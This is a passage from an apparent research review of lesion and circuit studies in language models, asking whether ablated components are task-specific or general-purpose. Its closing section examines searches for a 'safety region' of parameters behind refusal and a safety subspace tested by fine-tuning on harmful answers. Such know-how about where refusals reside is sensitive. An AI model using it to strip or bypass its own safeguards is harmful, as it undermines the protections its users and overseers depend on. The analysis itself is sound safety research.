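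In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deleted the two entries of the residual stream with the largest typical values, at every layer of six models. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.8 to 8.4 nats on ordinary text. A rise of 1.8 nats means the model gives the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability, and a rise of 8.4 means less than a four-thousandth. Deleting two random directions raised the loss by at most 0.2 nats. Because deletion sets the entries to zero, these numbers don't show how much of the damage came from losing information about the text.

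A super weight is a single parameter that a model needs in order to work. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one weight from Llama 7B, out of about 7 billion, made it unable to write meaningful text and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. The weight is in an early MLP block and helps produce a massive activation that persists through the later layers. The weight connects one neuron to one entry of the residual stream, so it is essential but has very few connections.

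### Measuring connections between heads

If a part can be indispensable without being a hub, we need to know whether network measures are any use for finding general-purpose components. Li and colleagues, who used attention heads in place of brain regions, calculated structural connectivity from the heads' weight matrices. For an earlier head A and a later head B, the output matrix W_OV describes what a head writes for a given input, and the matching matrix W_QK describes which tokens it attends to. A can influence B in three ways:

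- through the vector that B uses to search for tokens: SC_Q = ‖W_OV(A) W_QK(B)‖
- through the vectors that B compares with it: SC_K = ‖W_OV(A) W_QK(B)ᵀ‖
- through the content that B copies: SC_V = ‖W_OV(A) W_OV(B)‖

The bars stand for the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The symbol ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Total structural connectivity is the sum of the three. It grows with the size of the weights, so a head with large weights can look like a hub even if its output isn't particularly well aligned with what other heads read.

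Wang removes this effect by dividing by the sizes of the two matrices. If W is what one part writes and R is what another part reads, the coupling between them is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

For randomly oriented parts, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of entries in the stream, and this serves as the chance baseline for every pair. In the seven models Wang examined, 70% to 89% of head pairs were far from chance, and many of these were less aligned than expected by chance. In untrained models, nearly all pairs were close to chance.

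For functional connectivity, Li and colleagues correlate the sizes of the heads' outputs over the tokens t, x_i(t) = ‖o_i(t)‖, after using regression to remove what the length of the shared residual stream, r(t), can predict. For two heads, the corrected correlation is

(ρ_12 − ρ_1r ρ_2r) / √((1 − ρ_1r²)(1 − ρ_2r²)),

where ρ_12 is the correlation between the heads, and ρ_1r and ρ_2r are their correlations with the stream. Suppose both heads correlate with the stream at 0.9. If they correlate with each other at 0.81, the corrected value is 0, because the shared input explains all of it. If they correlate at 0.90, the corrected value is 0.47. The correction uses only the length of the stream, so heads that respond to the same content in it can still correlate without influencing each other.

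Li and colleagues then grouped the heads of GPT-2 Small by their functional connectivity and compared the groups with seven known types of head in the IOI circuit. About 81% of the circuit's heads fell into the main group for their type, compared with 70% in a model with random weights and about 66% with shuffled labels. The groups contain some information about function, but much of the agreement would occur by chance. Li and colleagues didn't ablate any heads, and they present the method as a source of hypotheses.

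Wang sorted GPT-2 Small's heads into five communities using only their weights, then tested one community of 30 heads. It contained all five known induction heads, which copy a pattern from earlier in the text. To measure copying, he gave the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact repeat and recorded how much the loss dropped from the first block to the second. Replacing the output of all 30 heads with averages eliminated 94.7% of this drop, while doing the same to random sets of heads in the same layers typically eliminated 1.9%. The five induction heads accounted for only 60.8%. Removing any one of the other 25 alone had almost no effect, so an experiment that ablates one head at a time would have missed them.

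### Whether the hubs are the parts that matter

The most direct test of hubs comes from Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. Their "neurons" are entries of the vector that passes between layers, not the neurons inside an MLP block. They correlated every pair of entries over the tokens of a text and averaged the results over a large collection of texts. In two small Qwen2.5 models, they picked the 50 entries with the highest degree in the averaged correlation network. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in every individual text.

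Next, they set 1% of the entries in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Zeroing a random 1% reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the most active 1% reduced it by at least 20%, and zeroing the hubs reduced it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest.

The larger models' scores probably fell more because they started higher, not because these models depend more on their hubs. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. If the reductions are relative to each model's normal score, a fall to 25% would imply that the smallest model started at about 46% and the largest at about 83%. Models of these sizes usually score close to that, so every model probably fell to guessing.

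The stable hubs may also be partly a product of massive activations. If two entries have unrelated values with a standard deviation of 1 over 99 tokens, but both reach 50 at the first token, they correlate at 0.96 over all 100 tokens. One extreme token can therefore make an entry look connected to many others in every text, and setting that entry to zero would do the kind of damage that Sun and colleagues saw. However, massive activations can't easily explain why removing the hubs did more harm than removing the most active entries. Zheng and colleagues could test this explanation by leaving out the first token and replacing the hubs with their averages.

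In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of units that are active together, using a method neuroscientists apply to brain scans to find networks. In GPT-2, disabling ten such groups, which together contained less than 2% of the units, lowered scores on all eight datasets they tested. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 92% to 54%, but accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell only from 79% to 74%. Disabling a random 15% of the units made little difference to either.

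In Qwen2.5-3B, disabling the groups reduced accuracy on the film reviews from 84% to zero. Guessing between two answers would still be right about half the time, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In a related test, the number of units in the groups varied between datasets, which suggests that Liu and colleagues identified the groups separately for each dataset. If so, we know that disabling a dataset's own groups lowers accuracy on it, but not whether disabling another dataset's groups would lower it as much. We need that comparison to tell a general-purpose component from a task-specific one.

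Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked blocks of weights in three Llama-based models to cognitive skills and grouped them into communities. Many blocks had high participation coefficients, meaning they had links to several communities. Retraining only the blocks linked to a skill did not clearly improve the model more than retraining the same number of random blocks, and retraining everything worked best. This suggests that the communities are a poor guide to where a model can learn a skill, but it doesn't show which parts of the model the skill needs.

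Removing highly connected parts can do far more harm than removing random ones, but it is still unclear whether their connections are the reason. Hubs may also have large or unusual activity, and most of these experiments set that activity to zero. A better test would compare hubs with equally active parts that have few connections, replace each part's activity with its average, and measure the effect on many unrelated abilities.

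### When a general collapse looks like a specific effect

Wang's study shows how easily general damage can be mistaken for a specific effect. Besides the community of heads, he found two directions in the residual stream he calls "induction-critical". Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of the gain from copying in six models. But the loss on ordinary text also rose, by 1.3 nats in GPT-2 Large and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B. The Pythia model could hardly predict text any more, so almost any other ability would have disappeared too. The name "induction-critical" is easier to defend for GPT-2 Large, where the general damage was smaller.

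Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem with their results in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They asked which parts of a language model make its activity useful for predicting human brain activity. In six models, they identified parameters that were important for English, Chinese and French alike and set the top 1% to zero. They then used the models' activity to predict brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%.

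In Qwen2.5-7B, lesioning these parameters also raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 possible tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text much worse than random guessing. Its activity would probably have become a poor match for almost anything related to language, so the lesion doesn't show that these parameters represent something the brain and the model share.

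They also tested models with randomly chosen parameters removed, and these still predicted brain activity better than the models with the targeted lesion. The number of missing parameters therefore can't explain the difference, but the loss of general competence still could. The researchers acknowledge this and propose two further controls. The first varies the size of the lesion to see how the effects grow. The second removes different parameters until the model's general language ability is equally bad, then compares how well the damaged models predict brain activity. If they predict it equally badly, the parameters in the targeted lesion had no special connection with the brain.

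Their language-specific lesions are more informative because they left the models largely working. In Mistral-8B, removing parameters important mainly for one language made predictions of brain activity less accurate, most of all for native speakers of that language. The English lesion also affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers. A general collapse would not easily produce this pattern, since it should harm predictions for all three groups whichever language the lesion targeted.

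## Whether circuits found for one task are specific to it

Before ablating parts of a model, researchers often search for the ones that affect its answers on one task. They call these parts a circuit and take them to cause the behaviour. But the search may return parts needed only for this task, parts needed for every task, or both.

### How researchers find a circuit

Activation patching starts with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one detail and so have different right answers. After "The keys on the table" the model should continue with "are", and after "The key on the table" with "is". A researcher runs the model on both inputs and records the activity of every part. She then reruns the first input, replaces one part's activity with its activity from the second input, and measures how much the model's preference for "are" falls. A large fall suggests that the part carries information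 about whether the subject is plural.

This takes a separate run for every part. Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks and about 350,000 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

score = (z − z′) × g,

where z is a neuron's activity on the first input, z′ is its activity on the second, and g is the gradient, the change in the model's preference for each unit of extra activity. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and g is 0.4, its score is 0.8. A neuron scores high only if its activity differs between the inputs and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

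The estimate assumes that the effect follows a straight line. If the gradient is near zero at the first input, even an important neuron gets a low score. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Another, RelP, changes the rules for computing the gradient. With each method, the highest-scoring parts form the circuit.

When researchers find a circuit for a task, they usually check that it is necessary, meaning that the task fails without it, and sometimes that it is sufficient, meaning that the task still works when they ablate everything else. Neither test shows that the circuit is specific to the task. The task also fails without any general-purpose component it depends on, and a sufficient circuit must contain all of those components.

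### Li and Subramani's test

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested directly whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI (completing a sentence with the right name), a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

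They compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks, which they drew from the rest of the model. They measured necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.67. This control shows that the circuit matters more than other parts of the model, but it can't show that the circuit matters more to this task than to others, because a general-purpose component would also pass this test.

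To measure that, they calculated the specificity gap:

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B,

where D(A, B) is the number of percentage points that accuracy on task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit. If addition loses 70 points without its own circuit and an average of 40 without each of the others, its gap is 30. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits of other tasks do.

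| Parts and search method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

The first three number columns give means, and the last gives medians. Circuits of heads and blocks were stable from one example to the next but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across the examples of a task, so a neuron circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on any one example. Replacing activity with its average instead of zero gave similar gaps: 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7 points.

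IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its own circuit didn't lower accuracy at all. The RelP gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7, while the other three had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1.

The circuits lack specificity partly because they are so large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of them and no attention heads. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model without them can probably do very little, and if two lesions both reduce accuracy to chance, the accuracy gap between them will be zero whatever the blocks do.

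The random control also has a problem here, because the circuit contains 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks and leaves only two for the control. Necessity may therefore partly reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing heads.

Results for smaller sets were more mixed. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of heads and blocks, addition's circuit was specific in most models. They also took the strictest circuits, which included only parts that appeared in every example, compared them in pairs, and ablated the parts that one circuit had and the other lacked. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

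### The parts that all six circuits share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head was an attention sink, which sent 76% of its attention from the final position to the beginning-of-text marker and 10% to the body of the prompt. Another sent 74% to the body, where it attended to whatever the task was about, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. The third divided its attention about equally between the marker and the body, and in multiple-choice questions it attended to the answer labels.

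The second head might therefore help with many tasks by fetching the relevant items from the prompt. But attention weights don't show what a head contributes to the answer, and Li and Subramani didn't investigate the function of the 14 MLP blocks that make up most of the shared set.

The circuit found can also depend more on the search method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So when someone reports "the circuit for addition", it matters which method they used.

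### Domain-specific neurons in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found more support for specificity. They studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The tasks included choosing a verb form, predicting the output of Python code, judging whether an object floats, and inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons.

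The neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons for one task while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the other member of the minimal pair, which favours the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were in different domains.

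| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss its neurons cause in other domains | Loss it suffers from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20 tasks) | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Language (8) | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Social reasoning (9) | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Formal reasoning supplies about two-thirds of the pairs within domains, so the 25.9% figure mostly reflects that domain. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average of about 19%. The formal tasks also include eight versions of simple arithmetic in digits or words, which we would expect to share neurons. The contrast is weakest for social reasoning, where it wasn't statistically significant in either direction.

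Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so an overlap of 3.0% is roughly 60 times what we would expect by chance. Chance overlap should be somewhat higher in practice because the important neurons are concentrated in certain layers, but tasks in different domains probably do share some neurons.

Tasks in one domain often have similar wording, but that probably doesn't fully explain why they share neurons. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, the groups matched the four domains well (0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Grouping the tasks by text similarity reached at most 0.39. The researchers also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Neuron overlap in this model separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

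The GPT-2 result is less reassuring than it seems because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer for both members of a pair, which left little for attribution patching to trace. A stronger control would take a model that can do the original task and have it do a different one on the same text. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes such a control, in which the model is given the same equation as in the arithmetic task but doesn't have to calculate the answer.

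Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the human brain's. They assigned tasks to domains according to the brain network each task probably uses, though they note that many of the tasks have never been tested with brain recordings. The comparison is least convincing for formal reasoning, which they match with the multiple-demand network. A model's counterpart to that network should be general-purpose, but ablating the formal-reasoning neurons reduced accuracy in other domains by only 3%.

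### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies largely agree about neurons, which both found to be fairly specific. Li and Subramani's negative result concerns attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which Han and colleagues didn't ablate.

Han and colleagues also found that neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although they were mostly different neurons. If 10 of an MLP block's 10,000 neurons matter for arithmetic and a different 10 matter for grammar, the block will appear in both circuits and removing it will impair both tasks, even though no neuron matters for both.

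The studies still differ on neurons, probably because they ablated different fractions of the neurons in models of different sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's neuron circuits contained about 0.9% of the neurons on average, and ablating another task's circuit typically reduced accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks by 26% to 31%. Han and colleagues ablated 0.1% and saw much smaller losses across domains. When they ablated more neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the contrast shrank.

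| Neurons ablated for each task | Loss within domains | Loss across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.3% | 2.0% | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0% | 6.2% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0% | 16.6% | 2.6 |

Li and Subramani saw the same trend. Their EAP-IG gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%. How specific a set of neurons looks therefore depends on how many neurons it contains. It may also depend on the size of the model, since a larger model might have more specialised parts, but neither study ablated whole blocks in a large model to test this.

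The type of ablation changes the size of the losses more than their pattern. Giving neurons the activity that favours the wrong answer removes information and also pushes the model towards that answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9%, compared with 8.0% when using average activity and 6.2% when using zeros. Accuracy in other domains fell by 2.7%, 0.6% and 0.7% respectively, so the neurons still looked specific to formal reasoning.

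The studies also differ in how they compare cells in the lesion-by-task table. The specificity gap compares cells within a column, while Han and colleagues report comparisons within both rows and columns. This can't explain why the overall results differ, because the specificity gap averaged over all tasks is the same in either direction. It is the mean of the cells that pair a task with its own circuit, minus the mean of all the other cells.

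For a single task, the direction of comparison can matter a lot, especially when circuits differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions has about 170 neurons, while the one for the colour questions has nearly 6,900. Comparing the effects of removing each circuit on the science questions makes the science circuit look less specific than it may be, because the colour circuit is 40 times larger. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the same number of neurons for every task. However, they never tested a task with its own neurons removed, so their results show specificity to a domain, not to a single task.

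### What minimal pairs leave out

Selecting neurons with minimal pairs may miss general-purpose components. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 50 after both "keys" and "key", and the model produces gibberish without it. Its score is (50 − 50) × g = 0, so it is left out of the circuit. Even if it were included, Han and colleagues' main ablation would replace 50 with 50 and change nothing. Their checks that replaced activities with zeros or averages can't reveal such neurons either, because they ablated the same selected neurons.

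Minimal pairs, like other matched contrasts, tend to miss whatever both answers need. Han and colleagues have good evidence that the neurons carrying the information that decides the answer differ between domains, but much less evidence about whether the models also contain neurons that every domain depends on.

Li and Subramani also used minimal pairs, but their circuits of heads and blocks contained many apparently general-purpose components. A block has thousands of neurons, and at least some will respond differently to the two inputs in almost any pair, which can give the whole block a high score. Setting the block to zero then also removes everything it does equally for both inputs, including computations that all tasks may need.

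Researchers could look for general-purpose neurons by selecting neurons with a measure that doesn't depend on a contrast, such as average activity, and testing how ablating them affects performance on all 46 tasks.

### Models with imitation aphasia

Neuropsychologists often classify aphasia by how a patient's speech breaks down. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to produce each type in 11 models by switching off attention heads. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia and on garbled model output. They then asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and switched off heads until the classifier gave the target label a probability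 above 50%. Finally, they switched back on every head that wasn't needed to keep it above 50%.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type). This suggests that the two types can be produced separately, but the lesions that produced them overlapped heavily. In a typical model, 54% of the heads in the smaller of the Broca and Wernicke lesions were also in the larger one, and across all pairs the overlap was three times that expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

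The Broca and Wernicke lesions also produced their target type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search hadn't used. They still did general damage, lowering the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions from 8.5 to 4. The search tried many combinations of heads and judged each by a single answer, so it could easily find a lesion that gave the right label by luck. Plaut's random lesions had already shown this problem in small networks.

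Adding a direction to the activations produced the target type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions in the same models. So there is some evidence that the models represent the two types differently, but little evidence that separate sets of heads are responsible for them.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) instead damaged one kind of weight matrix at a time in five models of about 1 billion parameters, without targeting any symptom, and recorded what went wrong. Damage to attention caused at least one symptom in 56.8% of answers and damage to MLP blocks in 59.4%, so neither was much more harmful overall. But MLP damage more often led to vague, repetitive or irrelevant text, while attention damage more often affected fluency and the forms of words. The mix of symptoms was largely unlike that of people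 with aphasia.

### Sparse features

If neuron circuits are specific but unstable, the neuron may be the wrong unit. Superposition would spread each feature over many neurons, and sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those features. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. The features were more consistent across examples than neurons were (17.3% compared with 9.4%), but most of this improvement came from the addition task. Consistency for heads and blocks was at least 91% on every task.

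The main advantage of feature circuits was that they had about a tenth as many parts. IOI also shows how a stable circuit may miss the features that the answer depends on. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

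Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features of Gemma 2 2B that were active together. They found groups for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city of". They then ablated the groups for one question at a time and tested the model on other questions it had previously answered correctly.

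| Ablated groups came from | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Changing verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the translation groups harmed only other translations, so they look specific when we compare their effects across tasks. But they look unspecific when we compare how much each set of groups affects translation, because removing the verb groups caused a loss of 36 points there, compared with 17 for the translation groups. Removing the verb groups also harmed the other tasks almost as much as their own, so they are closer to a general-purpose component.

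Part of this specificity comes from how Deng and colleagues chose the features. Before forming groups, they discarded every feature that was active on more than 1% of the words and word pieces in a large collection of text. In early experiments, ablating these frequently active features made the model's output incoherent. Discarding them makes the remaining groups easier to interpret, but they are also the features most likely to be general-purpose.

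### Reuse as a way to generalise

Circuits may overlap because the model has learned operations it can reuse, such as retrieving an item from the text. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour such operations, and that reusing them could help the model handle new tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) had found that about 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Medium also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The paper presented this as evidence that the model uses largely the same process for both tasks.

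Arithmetic provides better evidence that reuse helps. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located a circuit for sums written in digits and measured how much models used it for sums written in words. Models almost always answered wrong when they didn't use the circuit, and were more likely to answer right when they did, though still far from certain to. General machinery that is always active would have a harder time explaining why success on individual problems depends on whether the circuit is used.

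*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the most important neurons for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between the three formats peaked when the researchers included a fairly small number of neurons, then fell as they included more. This suggests that the formats share a compact set of neurons for arithmetic itself. If they shared only a large pool of generic neurons, the overlap should have kept growing.

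The circuits for two tasks can also share parts because both tasks require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language partly used the same components, but both required a yes or no, so the shared components might have combined the evidence or just produced the answer. The same doubt applies to the strong overlap between the RelP circuits for Li and Subramani's colour and science questions, which all require the letter of an option.

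Whether a study measures overlap or performance can change its conclusion. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for the rules of language with circuits for using language, for example to reason. The overlap between the two groups gave no sign of two separate systems. But when the researchers tested each circuit on other tasks, it did better on tasks of its own kind.

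To tell a shared method from general infrastructure, researchers need to ablate the parts that two circuits share and test an unrelated task. If a model uses the same mechanism for sums written in digits and in words, removing it should impair both kinds of sum and leave grammar intact. If the ablation also impairs grammar, the overlap is weak evidence that the model does both kinds of sum in the same way.

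## Locating safety-relevant behaviour in a language model

To refuse a harmful request, a model must process the text, detect the harm, select a refusal and generate it. A search for the parts involved in refusal will therefore also find parts that handle reading and writing in general. In studies of grammar, researchers can control for these general parts by comparing minimal pairs such as "key" and "keys". This is harder for safety, because turning a harmful request into a harmless one usually changes the topic as well.

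Many researchers have looked for a safety region, a set of parameters said to produce a model's safe behaviour. If one exists, a developer could keep those parameters fixed while training the model on something else, and the model might stay safe.

### Four searches for a safety region

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose that a meaningful safety region should meet three criteria:

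- Reliability: changing the region changes how safely the model answers harmful requests.
- Locality: changing the region leaves unrelated abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different collections of harmful requests lead to the same region.

Earlier papers had partly tested the first two, so Li and colleagues concentrated on the third. They used four published methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one because both scores came from the same 2024 paper. For each method, they assembled ten collections of harmful requests, the original and nine new ones, each with 100 to 2,000 examples. They searched for a safety region with each collection separately.

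The researchers measured overlap by extending the Jaccard index to ten regions, dividing the number of parts in all ten by the number in at least one. They then used the method that had identified the regions to find the parts most important for ordinary requests, deleted those parts from every region and measured the overlap again.

| Method | What the region consists of | Overlap | Overlap after the deletion |
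|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small add-on trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Consecutive layers | Not reproducible | Not reproducible |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs. Most of the overlaps before the deletion lay between 0.28 and 0.72. The 0.01 came from one Mistral model.

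SafeLayer works in two stages. The first compares the model's activity on pairs of ordinary requests with its activity on pairs of one ordinary and one harmful request. Li and colleagues confirmed with all ten collections that the two kinds of pair start to diverge in the middle layers. The second stage searches for the exact boundaries of the "safety layers". It scales the weights of a run of layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The count should change most when the run covers exactly the safety layers.

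The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues counted them with GPT-4, whose judgements agreed closely with a human's. They couldn't reproduce the published results. In Llama 2, the counts peaked at several different layers, from 16 to 29, depending partly on the questions. There is good evidence that the middle layers distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, but a model might do that just by understanding them. The evidence that a specific block of layers is responsible for safety is weak.

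### How much overlap to expect

A low overlap score across ten regions doesn't show that the regions have little in common, because a weight counts as shared only if it belongs to all ten. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 belong to all ten regions and 20 to that region alone. Together the regions contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights, so the overlap is only 80/280, or 0.29, although any two of the regions would overlap by 0.67. SNIP scored 0.29 in Llama-2-7B-Chat with its strictest cut-off. The score would also be 0.29 if only 31 of each region's 100 weights belonged to all ten regions and each of the others belonged to nine.

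We also need to know how much overlap to expect if the method finds nothing specific to safety. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share practically none, and SNIP and Wanda easily exceed that baseline. But it is too low, because some weights probably matter for nearly any text and would also recur across ten collections of recipes. Running each method on ten collections of ordinary requests would give a better baseline, but Li and colleagues used only one such collection.

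Their test was lenient in one respect, because nine of the ten collections came from the same source and had almost the same mix of topics. With SafeNeuron in Llama 3, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap after the deletion by only 3.3%, so the overlap seemed to have settled. Adding the original collection last instead lowered it by 23.7%. For SNIP and Wanda, collections on more similar kinds of harm also gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, so these methods may partly be finding weights for topics such as drugs or cybercrime.

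### Whether the stable part is specific to safety

Li and colleagues don't spell it out, but their figures imply that most of the neurons shared by all ten regions were also important for ordinary requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, deleting the parts used for ordinary requests cut SafeNeuron's overlap from 0.62 to 0.16. If the ten regions together contained 100 neurons, 62 would belong to all ten, and the deletion would have had to remove at least 55 of those 62 to lower the overlap to 7/45, or 0.16. It would have had to remove even more of them if it also removed neurons outside this stable core. By the same calculation, more than four-fifths of the core was also important for ordinary requests in each of the other three models.

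So the most reproducible part of SafeNeuron's "safety region" seems to be mostly what the model also uses for ordinary requests. The dispute over lesion network mapping is similar, since much of what the published brain maps shared came from the normal connectome. However, those maps were supposed to show different disorders, whereas the ten regions were all supposed to show the same behaviour, so they would also agree if the safety region were real.

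The stable core may not be a general-purpose component, because a neuron's high importance score on one collection of ordinary requests doesn't show that most tasks fail without it. Researchers could test this by ablating the core alone and measuring several unrelated abilities. A small part of the core survived the deletion, and this part is the best candidate for something specific to safety.

Li and colleagues leave open whether a safety region exists. The parts of the model involved in safety might vary with the request, or other neurons might take over when the usual ones are unavailable, much as in self-repair. The researchers present their results as an assessment of the methods' consistency, and don't deny that some have worked in particular settings.

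### Safety as a direction of change in the weights

Safety might instead correspond to a combination of small changes spread over the whole model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which has had further training to be helpful and harmless. They then split the difference into directions and ranked them by how much of the difference each accounts for. Other researchers had proposed that the subspace formed by the top directions carries safety.

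Next, they trained the aligned model either on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay inside the subspace:

change kept = U Uᵀ × (new change),

where the columns of U are the top directions. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, keeping it should preserve harmful learning much better than it preserves maths. The results for Llama 2 7B, when they kept half of the directions, were as follows.

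| Part of the new change kept | Accuracy after maths training | Harmfulness after harmful training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Random half | 0.25 | 2.09 or 2.15 |
| Top half | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

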